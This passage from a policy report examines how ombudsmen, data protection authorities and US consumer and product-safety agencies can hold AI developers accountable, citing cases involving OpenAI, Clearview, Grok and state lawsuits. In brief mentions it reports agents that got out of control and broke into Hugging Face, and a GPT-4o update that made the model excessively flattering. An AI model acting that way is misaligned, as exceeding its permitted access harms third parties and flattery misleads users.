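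Another case, the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), concerns an alleged conflict of interest in the Commission's appointment of a special envoy for industrial AI. An industry can influence a regulator through the people the regulator appoints as well as through lobbying. A court would seldom hear a case about such an appointment, because few people could show that it had harmed them personally.

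On 3 December 2026, Anjinho also opened an inquiry on her own initiative into how the Commission handles infringement complaints (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission’s handling of infringement complaints*, 2026). In an infringement complaint, someone tells the Commission that an EU country is breaking EU law. The Commission can then take the country to the Court of Justice but does not have to.

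The inquiry could affect how well the AI Act works, although it is not specifically about AI. Many member states have been slow to notify the Commission of a contact point for supervising AI systems. A person who has nowhere to take a complaint about a lending system could report the member state to the Commission. If the Commission did nothing for years, the person's next step would be to complain to the European Ombudsman.

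Such delays do occur. In August 2026 the European Ombudsman decided a case about how long the Commission had taken to handle a complaint, with a 2018 file number, about Spanish water-sports concessions. In another case, the Ombudsman found nothing wrong with the Commission's assessment but suggested that it always give complainants adequate reasons when it intends to close a file.

### Can the other side ignore an ombudsman?

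Critics object that a recommendation is of little use if its recipient can refuse it. The Commission's treatment of urgent legislation partly supports this objection. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making* describes three complaints that the Commission had skipped normal steps when preparing proposals on company sustainability rules, farm policy and migrant smuggling. Anjinho found maladministration in November 2025 because the Commission had not properly explained or documented its reasons.

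In its February 2026 response, the Commission agreed to record and explain such departures in future and to consider being more transparent when it judges that a proposal is urgent. The inquiry into the sustainability proposal, which opened in May 2025, ended in June 2026 with a decision that further inquiries were not justified, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning how the Commission prepared a legislative proposal* (2025). ClientEarth, an environmental law charity that had complained about the Commission's conduct, promised to keep pressing the Commission until it turned its commitments into concrete safeguards. Those commitments applied to future proposals, so the groups that had missed their chance to comment on the earlier ones gained little.

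Defenders can point to the high acceptance rate for the European Ombudsman's proposals, which The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* mentions. The rate is encouraging but hard to interpret, because an ombudsman who expects resistance may ask for less, such as a promise to write down reasons next time, which is easy to accept.

Publicity works better on a public body than on a company. The Commission depends on the European Parliament, which can question it about an ombudsman's findings, but a developer may decide that a critical report will cost it less than changing a product. For complaints against companies, an AI ombudsman should therefore have the power to make binding awards, at least for modest sums. Companies would want a right to appeal on points of law, which is reasonable as long as they cannot use it to make a complainant who is owed €2,000 give up.

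### Harm that no single complaint reveals

In the refund case, some customers noticed their loss, but some harms are invisible to everyone who suffers them. If hiring software rejects older applicants slightly more often than equally qualified younger ones, each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, which might have been fair. An ombudsman who waits for complaints would miss the problem, and might dismiss a complaint about it for lack of evidence.

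Some ombudsmen can start an inquiry without a complaint. The European Ombudsman has this power but uses it sparingly. It opened 11 such "strategic" inquiries in 2025, according to The Brussels Times, and 480 that began with complaints, by its own count. Strategic inquiries take staff away from people waiting for an answer, so an office with a growing caseload will tend to do fewer of them.

Consumer groups could also complain on behalf of many people, as Corporate Europe Observatory did for the public. A group could send in test applications that differ only in the applicant's age, which would give the ombudsman evidence that no single applicant has. This would work for systems that anyone can try, but not for those that a bank or a police force uses internally. A regulator or an auditor with access to records is better placed to find discrimination in internal systems, and an ombudsman could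 then help the people affected get a remedy.

### When chatbots send people to the ombudsman

AI also makes it easier to complain. The European Ombudsman received 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 in 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025*. The Ombudsman's office attributes part of the increase to AI tools that suggest the Ombudsman to people looking for help with the EU administration. The office has about 75 staff, and Anjinho, the Ombudsman, has warned that better working methods can absorb only so much of the extra work.

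The European figures suggest that chatbots told people where to complain, which is different from writing the complaints. They do not establish that AI-written complaints have overwhelmed services like this one, which some people fear will happen, and nobody has published a count of such complaints. When a chatbot helps someone with a good case find the right office, the system has succeeded, even if the office has more work as a result.

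Staff are nevertheless under pressure. The Brussels Times reported that the European Ombudsman opened 492 inquiries in 2025, only 19% more than the year before. That is about 14 inquiries for every 100 complaints, down from about 18. The Ombudsman's own activity report puts the rise in complaints slightly higher, at 56%, and the rise in complaints within its mandate at 42%, so the share it had no power to consider must have grown. Chatbots may be sending people to the wrong place, but the figures cannot confirm this.

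An ombudsman could reduce the burden without making it harder for individuals to complain. Most schemes already require people to approach the company first, which settles some disputes. An online form could use a few questions to redirect anyone whose complaint belongs elsewhere. Staff could group near-identical complaints and investigate one fully, which would also help reveal faults like the one in the refund case.

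Fees are riskier, because even a small one would deter someone who has lost €20. Since April 2025, Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service has charged claims companies and other professional representatives up to £250 per case after a free allowance, and less if their client wins. Individuals still pay nothing. The fee discourages firms from using AI to send in thousands of weak complaints, but it would not stop individuals from doing the same with a free chatbot.

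Ombudsmen could use AI themselves to sort complaints and summarise files. Anjinho has contacted the EU's anti-fraud office and its data protection supervisor about the effects of generative AI and possible new ways of working. An automated sorter could wrongly reject a badly written complaint about a serious problem, especially if its training had biased it towards the fluent style that chatbots produce. An office that uses one should let people ask a member of staff to review a rejection, and should regularly check a sample of the complaints the software rejected.

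## What data protection authorities have achieved against AI companies

The rejected loan applicant in the earlier example can also complain to a data protection authority, because the bank used information about her when it turned her down. These public bodies enforce the law on personal data, which means any information about an identifiable living person. Every EU country has at least one, and so does Britain. Unlike most public ombudsmen, they can give companies binding orders.

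Data protection authorities acted against AI developers before Europe had a law on AI. In March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT, Italy's authority, the Garante, banned OpenAI from using the personal data of people in Italy.

### Powers older than chatbots

The authorities could act early because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied since May 2018. Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Developers train chatbots on text from the web, which is full of names, opinions and biographies, and they store what users type. The GDPR covers both activities. It also applies to companies outside Europe that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour.

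The GDPR requires each authority to be independent. Its members may not take instructions from a government or a company, and the state must give it the staff and money it needs. The authority can demand documents, enter a company's premises and examine the data it holds. It can order the company to delete data or stop using it, temporarily or for good. For the most serious breaches, it can impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both limits are higher than those the AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose models.

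Under the GDPR, anyone can complain to a data protection authority free of charge, and a complainant who hears nothing for three months can take the authority to court. But the authority cannot award compensation, so a person who has lost money still has to sue the company.

The loan applicant may gain more from the rules on automated decisions. If software alone refused her the loan, she can generally ask the bank to have a person review the decision and to explain how the software reached it. She already has these rights, even though the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems have been postponed.

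### One lead authority for each company

A chatbot available throughout the EU could attract investigations in all 27 countries. To prevent this, the GDPR puts one "lead authority" in charge of a company's cross-border activities. This is the authority in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is their lead authority, as its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) explains.

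The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit. The Board's decision is binding.

This arrangement gives companies a single regulator to deal with, but it slows cases down. One office has to investigate many of the world's largest companies, and other authorities must wait for its draft decision even if the complaints came from their own residents. In September 2026 the Irish authority fined Google €403 million for unlawfully using people's location data. It had begun investigating in 2020 (The Irish Times, *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches*, 2026), and some of the complaints dated from 2018 (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than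 €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026). A newer EU regulation sets deadlines of 12 to 15 months for most cross-border investigations, with extensions for complex ones, but it applies only from April 2027.

Another authority can act if a case affects only people in its own country or if the lead authority declines to take it. It can also act provisionally if the matter is urgent. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so every national authority can act against it. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT.

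### OpenAI in Italy

ChatGPT suffered a data breach on 20 March 2023. The Garante began investigating on its own initiative after reading press reports about a bug, according to its later decision, Garante (2024). On 30 March it imposed a temporary ban, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and gave OpenAI a list of changes to make.

OpenAI made most of the changes within weeks. It published a privacy notice, introduced an age check and let people refuse the use of their data for training, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts. The ban also affected people outside Italy, because OpenAI offered the new opt-out form throughout the EU, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

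The Garante brought formal charges against OpenAI in January 2024 and fined it €15 million on 2 November that year. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the data breach to the regulator and had begun training on personal data without identifying a legal basis. It also criticised OpenAI's privacy policy and lack of age verification, and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

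OpenAI challenged the decision in a Rome court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). The court did not rule on whether OpenAI broke the GDPR, because it decided the case on the lead-authority rule alone. On 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante brought its charges, the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland.

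The Garante had sent Ireland its files on breaches it considered still under way and kept those on breaches it considered finished. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion that a pending case passes to a new lead authority if nobody has yet made a final decision. The court also thought it illogical to make the choice of regulator depend on the type of breach, because a regulator would have to examine the breach before knowing whether it had the authority to do so.

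Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the ruling may leave no authority able to punish OpenAI for how it launched ChatGPT. They doubt that Ireland can act on conduct that ended before OpenAI was established there. They also worry about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. Under the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could gain recognition for a new EU office a month before a fine was due, and the authorities that had prepared the pending cases would lose them all.

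The court said that the lead authority continues such cases, as the Board's opinion describes. But that opinion is guidance, and the EU's Court of Justice has not decided whether a lead authority can take over cases about breaches that ended before the company set up in the EU. No other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The Garante had not then decided whether to appeal. Unless a higher court rules otherwise, a developer under investigation has a good reason to open an EU office before the authority reaches its decision.

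### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photographs of faces from the web and uses them to identify people, a service it sells mainly to police forces. Because it has no establishment in the EU, each national authority can fine it, but only for using the data of people in its own country (heise online, *Clearview*).

France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined Clearview roughly €100 million in total, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group that campaigns against the company. The Dutch authority imposed the largest single fine, €30.5 million, in May 2024. It also issued four orders to end the violations, with further penalties for disobeying them (EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*). According to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024),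 the orders effectively require Clearview to stop operating in the EU. In 2023, Austria's authority ordered the company to delete one complainant's data and appoint a representative in the EU (EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI*, 2023).

Clearview did not challenge the EU decisions in court. It ignored them, according to noyb, and the authorities found no way to enforce them, so they have apparently collected little or nothing in fines. Aleid Wolfsen, the head of the Dutch authority, has looked into holding the company's managers personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). Austrian law allows prison sentences for some violations, which could matter to a manager who travels to Europe even if the company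 has no money there.

In May 2022 Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7.5 million and served it with an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview challenged the ICO in court, and a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025. Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it in October 2026.

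Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour and argues that British law does not apply to its work for foreign governments. Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the ICO in the case, replies that only governments themselves are immune (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). No judgment had been reported by early December. Even if the ICO wins, the first tribunal must still decide whether the fine and the notice were justified.

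Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could put it out of business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The order threatens the company more than the fine does, because Clearview sells searches of a database and cannot carry on without the data. But the EU's orders against Clearview were no easier to enforce than the fines. The Garante's ban worked on OpenAI because OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian users.

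### Grok and other training cases

Grok is a chatbot made by the AI developer xAI and available on the social network X. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the country's High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training Grok on public posts by EU users. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, this was the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. The lead-authority rule did not prevent quick action, because Ireland was the lead authority and chose to act.

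In November 2026 the Irish authority intervened again, over an AI agent called Grok Bot. X had been training AI models on information the agent gathered about other people. The authority considered this a serious concern and asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice (EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*). Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* describes the halt as provisional. Agents make this kind of problem more likely, because an agent with access to somebody's messages can read what friends and colleagues wrote, even though they never consented.

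In June 2024, after talks with Ireland's data protection authority, Meta paused its plan to train language models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. It resumed the plan in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way for users to object and filters on what the models produce.

The Irish authority handles much of its AI work through voluntary talks with companies before they release a product, separately from its formal inquiries. These talks can prevent a violation, whereas the Google fine came six years into an investigation. But the public learns little about them, and they don't produce rulings that other developers have to follow. The Cross-Border Data Forum sees a growing gap between the guidance authorities publish on AI and the formal decisions they take.

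Authorities can also act on what a chatbot produces, because a recognisable picture of a real person is personal data. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had Grok undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites figures showing that users generated at least 23,000 sexual images of children. The Garante issued a formal warning about Grok, ChatGPT and similar tools, but addressed it to the people who use them to make fake images (Garante, 2026). The European Commission is investigating the Grok images under the Digital Services Act.

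### How many fines survive, and who pays

The website Enforcement Tracker lists 3,050 fines under the GDPR. Clearview's Dutch fine of €30.5 million ranks 25th (Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI Inc*), so fewer than 1% are larger. Large fines often end up in court.

| Company and authority | Sanction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Luxembourg | €746 million (2021) | Annulled in March 2026; the authority may reassess the case |
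| Clearview, four EU countries | About €100 million in total | Not challenged, apparently unpaid |
| Clearview, UK | £7.5 million (2022) | Dispute over jurisdiction in the Court of Appeal |
| TikTok, UK | £12.7 million (2023) | TikTok lost its appeal in August 2026 |
| OpenAI, Italy | €15 million (2024) | Annulled in March 2026 |
| TikTok, Ireland | €530 million and a ban on data transfers (2025) | Authority reconsidering the ban after a court ruling |
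| Google, Ireland | €403 million (2026) | Not payable until a court confirms it |

The Irish authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). That is less than 0.5% of the total and less than the authority's 2024 budget of about €28 million. Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, and a company that appeals can keep its money for years, so the low figure does not mean that courts have cancelled the other fines.

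In two of the losses in the table, the courts did not clear the company of wrongdoing. The Luxembourg court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but annulled the fine because the authority had not properly assessed Amazon's fault or whether the amount was proportionate. The Rome court never examined OpenAI's conduct. By June 2026, the Irish authority was reconsidering its ban on TikTok's data transfers, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

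Fines can survive an appeal, as when TikTok failed to overturn its British penalty for illegally using the data of more than 1.4 million children under 13 (Harris-Davison, 2026, in *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine*). But the fine dated from 2023, so even a case the regulator won took more than three years to get through the appeal.

These cases suggest that an AI regulator should expect to wait years for a large fine and be as careful with its procedure as with its evidence. Orders have produced results sooner when the company wanted to stay in the market, as OpenAI did in Italy.

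### A dangerous model without personal data

The authorities' independence and their power to stop a product quickly would be just as useful against other AI harms. The Garante banned OpenAI from using Italians' data only ten days after the breach, without needing a minister's approval, even though ChatGPT was already very popular.

However, the authorities' powers depend on personal data. Suppose a company trains a model only on chemical structures and laboratory measurements, and plans to publish its weights even though it can help design a nerve agent. A data protection authority could not demand safety tests, delay the release or order a withdrawal, because the company used no personal data.

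If the company instead sold access through a website, it would hold its customers' names and questions. The authority could then check how the company used and protected this information, and could stop the company from processing it if the company broke the rules. But a company that followed the data protection rules could continue to sell help with nerve agents.

Most general-purpose models learn from web text, which often includes personal data, so data protection authorities usually have some power over their developers. This power does not cover every danger a model creates. For example, removing every biography from OpenAI's training data might not make its models any worse at hacking. The GDPR requires companies to assess high risks to people before they begin some kinds of processing, but only risks from the use of personal data. In its December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European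 Data Protection Board also accepted that a finished model may be anonymous, in which case the GDPR may not apply to running it, even though it applied to the training.

The same limit applies to accident reports. The GDPR normally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach to an authority, but only if the breach involves personal data. If rogue agents like those that broke into Hugging Face copied users' private details, the company they attacked might have to report it, but it would not have to if they took only the answers to a test, even though the agents would be equally out of control.

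### Should these authorities regulate AI?

The European Data Protection Board recommended in 2024 that member states make their data protection authorities responsible for many high-risk systems under the AI Act. These authorities already exist in every member state, have legal guarantees of independence and know how to handle complaints from the public. Using them could also have saved time in the many states that were slow to notify a contact point for AI. A loan applicant and a bank would also find it simpler if one office examined the bank's lending assistant under both the AI Act and data protection law.

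Opponents reply that the authorities already struggle with their work. An office that needs six years to decide a case about location data may not have time for a second, equally complicated law. Its lawyers and data specialists may also know little about testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon. And an authority dedicated to privacy may give privacy too much weight. For instance, testing a lending system for racial bias may require data about applicants' race, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data.

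A further objection is that regulators may intervene too late. Reed and colleagues, who studied data protection among other systems, argue that supervision after the event no longer manages risk effectively when AI acts autonomously. A company may not be able to predict what an agent will do, and the agent can act before anyone intervenes. The Irish authority's talks with developers before a release partly address this problem, but they are voluntary and cover only data protection.

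There is a strong case for using these authorities to oversee systems that make decisions about individuals, such as those used in lending and hiring, because personal data is central to almost every complaint about them and the authorities could start with the powers and staff they already have. The case is weak for the most advanced models. An authority would need experts to test them and powers over safety that do not depend on personal data, and little of its existing work would help.

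Legislators who give these authorities a wider role should also change the lead-authority rule. An authority that has formally charged a company could keep the case until it decides, even if the company opens an office in another country. The company would still have one regulator for its later conduct, but it could not escape a nearly finished case by moving.

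## What consumer protection and product safety agencies can do

A data protection authority can act against an AI developer only over personal data, but consumer protection and product safety agencies look at whether a company is misleading or endangering the people who use its products. In the United States, these agencies can punish deception, recall dangerous products and, for some products, refuse permission to sell them.

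| Power | Main US agencies | Who must prove what | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing deception | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | The agency: that a claim was likely to mislead customers | An order to stop, sometimes with a penalty |
| Recall after sale | Consumer Product Safety Commission, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | The agency: that a defect makes the product dangerous | Free repair, replacement or refund |
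| Approval before sale | Food and Drug Administration | The company: that the product is safe and works | Permission to sell it for stated uses |

To punish a company or recall its product, an agency has to find the evidence, much of which an AI developer keeps to itself. If the product needs approval before it can be sold, the company has to provide that evidence to enter the market.

### Punishing deception

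The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choice. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the US privacy group EPIC, states more generally that no law exempts AI.

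The FTC usually starts by demanding documents and written answers. If it finds a violation, it can bring the case before an administrative judge or a court, but most companies settle by accepting an order that typically lasts 20 years. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. A company that later breaks its order faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

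State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and many can seek penalties for a first violation. Florida's maximum is $10,000 for each violation that the company knew, or should have known, was unfair or deceptive. The total depends on what the court counts as one violation. If a company misled a million users with 20 advertisements, it could owe up to $200,000 if the court counts each advertisement, or up to $10 billion if it counts each user.

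To win a penalty for deception, an agency has to prove only that a company's claims were likely to mislead. It does not have to prove that a chatbot caused someone's death, as the Raine family must. But a court may dismiss a vague boast as advertising talk that nobody takes literally. Deception law is also weak against a company that sells a dangerous product but describes it truthfully, for example by accurately advertising its model's skill at designing nerve agents.

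It is also unclear how far a developer is responsible for deception by its users. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews, and Rytr accepted an order. The FTC cancelled the order in December 2025, citing the Trump administration's policy of removing burdens on AI. It would be even harder to use this argument against the developer of a general-purpose model that can also write fake reviews.

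In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's developer and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. It asked how they test for harm before and after release, enforce age limits and make money from users' attention. The FTC issued the orders for an industry study, without alleging wrongdoing, but it can open a case if the answers reveal a violation. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

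### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has also required companies to delete models built with data they should not have had. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, allegedly misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the photos and any face recognition models it developed with them. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over an app that collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' consent.

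These companies could delete a model and keep most of their business, but a developer of general-purpose models might lose its main product. Suppose it trained that model partly on conversations with young children, without their parents' consent. Even if the conversations made up only a thousandth of the training data, the developer would have to retrain the model, perhaps from scratch, because nobody can reliably remove their influence from the finished model.

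The developer would argue in court that deleting the model immediately was disproportionate. Everalbum and WW settled, so their cases do not show how a judge would rule. An agency would be more likely to win an order requiring the developer to delete the conversations, keep them out of future models and retire the current model by a fixed date. Developers replace their models often, so such an order would cost them much less than immediate deletion.

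### Ten states against OpenAI

Kentucky brought the first state case against an AI chatbot in early 2026, when it sued Character.AI's developer over harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims, nine of them also against Sam Altman personally. Four of the ten claims rely on the state's consumer protection law. The others include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a whole community.

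Florida accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring the public that ChatGPT is safe, reliable and properly tested, and of making it imitate human feelings to win users' trust. The complaint quotes OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". A court could more easily test whether that was true than it could test a general commitment to safety. Some of the other evidence is weaker, such as a study cited to show that ChatGPT is unreliable, which found errors in about 45% of answers about the news but covered several companies' chatbots.

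The complaint relies only on Florida law. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails set by a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists the request as undecided. If the judge granted the injunction, a state trial court would have more control over OpenAI's research than any federal agency has.

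On 3 August, 15 other states demanded that OpenAI explain the intrusion into Hugging Face, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). On 14 October, Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts.

Bernard and Hendrix point out that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. In their view, OpenAI created a false appearance of safety with the age ratings it claimed for its app and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on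 safety research. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so consumer law may apply to the Hugging Face intrusion even if California's reporting law does not.

The states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). This demand would be hard to justify as a remedy for misleading advertising. A court can easily order a company to stop making a false claim or add a warning, but it has no accepted test for alignment.

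*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that all the allegations may concern events before OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections do not work as intended. Even a much safer version would not excuse earlier false claims, but it would weaken the case for ordering changes now.

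OpenAI is right that a lawsuit binds only the company that loses or settles it. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state. It then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, though the settlement did not require them to.

Texas became the tenth state to sue when it filed a case against OpenAI and Altman on 23 October over harmful advice and a chatbot it called addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Its attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the US Senate with heavy support from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). The court will judge the evidence whatever Paxton's motives were, but political motives can affect which company an elected attorney general chooses to sue.

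### How a recall works

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers thousands of household products. A company that learns its product may have a dangerous defect must report it within 24 hours. CPSC staff assess the danger and usually negotiate a voluntary recall. If the company refuses, the CPSC can order a recall after a hearing.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does similar work for vehicles. It looks for patterns in complaints and crash reports, investigates in stages, and can request a recall and ultimately order one. In August 2021 it began investigating Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but needs an attentive driver. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part.

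In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent the cars a software update with stronger warnings to pay attention, so owners did not have to visit a garage. Some updated cars then crashed, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation, this time into whether the update was adequate. Owners had to opt in to part of the update, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

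A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace the model even more easily. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. This had the effect of a recall, but OpenAI made the decision alone, and no agency had a duty to check the replacement the way NHTSA checked Tesla's update.

No US agency clearly has the power to order such a recall. NHTSA covers only vehicles, and the law behind the CPSC covers "articles" sold to consumers, which may not include software sold on its own. The CPSC could recall a talking toy but probably not the model it runs on. In November 2025 the toy company FoloToy stopped selling a teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, after a consumer group found that it discussed sex and explained where to find knives. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models. FoloToy put the bear back on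 sale soon afterwards, after its own review.

### What is the defect when answers vary?

A cracked rung is an obvious defect in a ladder, but one dangerous answer does not prove that a chatbot's design is faulty, because the chatbot may answer the same question well 999 other times. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The developer chose how to make the die, though not which side came up. Any defect lies in how often dangerous answers occur and in what the developer knew about them.

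Car safety law already has such a test. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, a US appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal use, including failures caused by foreseeable misuse. A regulator could apply this test to a chatbot by sampling its answers, but it would have to decide what number is significant. Hilbert's figures imply about 20 billion ChatGPT messages a week, so a fault in one message per million would occur 20,000 times a week.

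The Florida Attorney General argues that ChatGPT's design is defective on three grounds:

- *It is less safe than ordinary users expect.* People would not expect a chatbot to suggest self-harm, but they have few settled expectations about what else it might do.
- *Its risks outweigh its benefits.* A court would have to weigh several deaths against everything ChatGPT does for its users, from homework to computer programming.
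- *A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm.* This is probably the easiest to test, because other models provide a comparison.

Hilbert cites a child-safety benchmark that scores how well models avoid emotional grooming and manipulation. Grok 4 scored 0%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90%. OpenAI's scores rose from 8% for GPT-4o to 90% for GPT-5.2, then fell to 77% for GPT-5.4. Hilbert concludes that the differences reflect business choices rather than technical limits.

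The scores support this for recent models, though one benchmark cannot show all the reasons for a design. They help Florida less with earlier deaths. Adam Raine used GPT-4o and died in April 2025, eight months before GPT-5.2 came out. Florida would have to show, for instance with warnings from OpenAI's own researchers, that the company could have built something safer at the time.

### Recalling weights that anyone can copy

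Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and then finds that the model gives detailed instructions for disabling a water treatment plant. An agency orders a recall, so the developer takes down the official copy, warns users and publishes a safer version. But anyone who downloaded the old version can keep it, and a person who wants to attack a water plant has good reason to.

Ordinary recalls are also incomplete. CPSC figures from 2017 suggest that companies had corrected only about 6% of the recalled products already in consumers' hands. But an old toaster eventually breaks, while someone with one remaining copy of a model can make thousands more.

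The agency would achieve most by approaching the companies that run the model for large numbers of customers. These companies are easy to find, and most would rather switch to the safer version than knowingly offer a dangerous one. This would protect people from accidental harm but would not stop a determined attacker. A check helps against attackers only if it happens before the developer publishes the weights.

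### Approval before sale

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes such checks on medicines. A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to try it on people. Early trials use a few dozen volunteers, mainly to find a safe dose. Later trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company submits the results, and the FDA normally aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application, or six for urgent drugs. The agency can require further studies after approval and withdraw a drug that turns out to be dangerous.

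Each approval is for a stated use, such as treating high blood pressure in adults. This is why the FDA could authorise more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, many of which read scans. A device that looks for strokes, for example, can be judged on how well it detects them. The FDA also lets makers of these devices agree some changes in advance, so they do not need a new application for every update.

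A general-purpose model has no stated use. A developer could propose one, such as helping teenagers with homework, then give the model to 3,000 teenagers for six months and compare them with a similar group who didn't have it. The trial could reveal common problems, such as worse sleep or less learning, but might miss rare ones. If *n* people take part and none suffers a particular harm, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 teenagers, that is one in 1,000. If ten million teenagers then used the model, up to 10,000 could suffer a harm that no one in the trial did.

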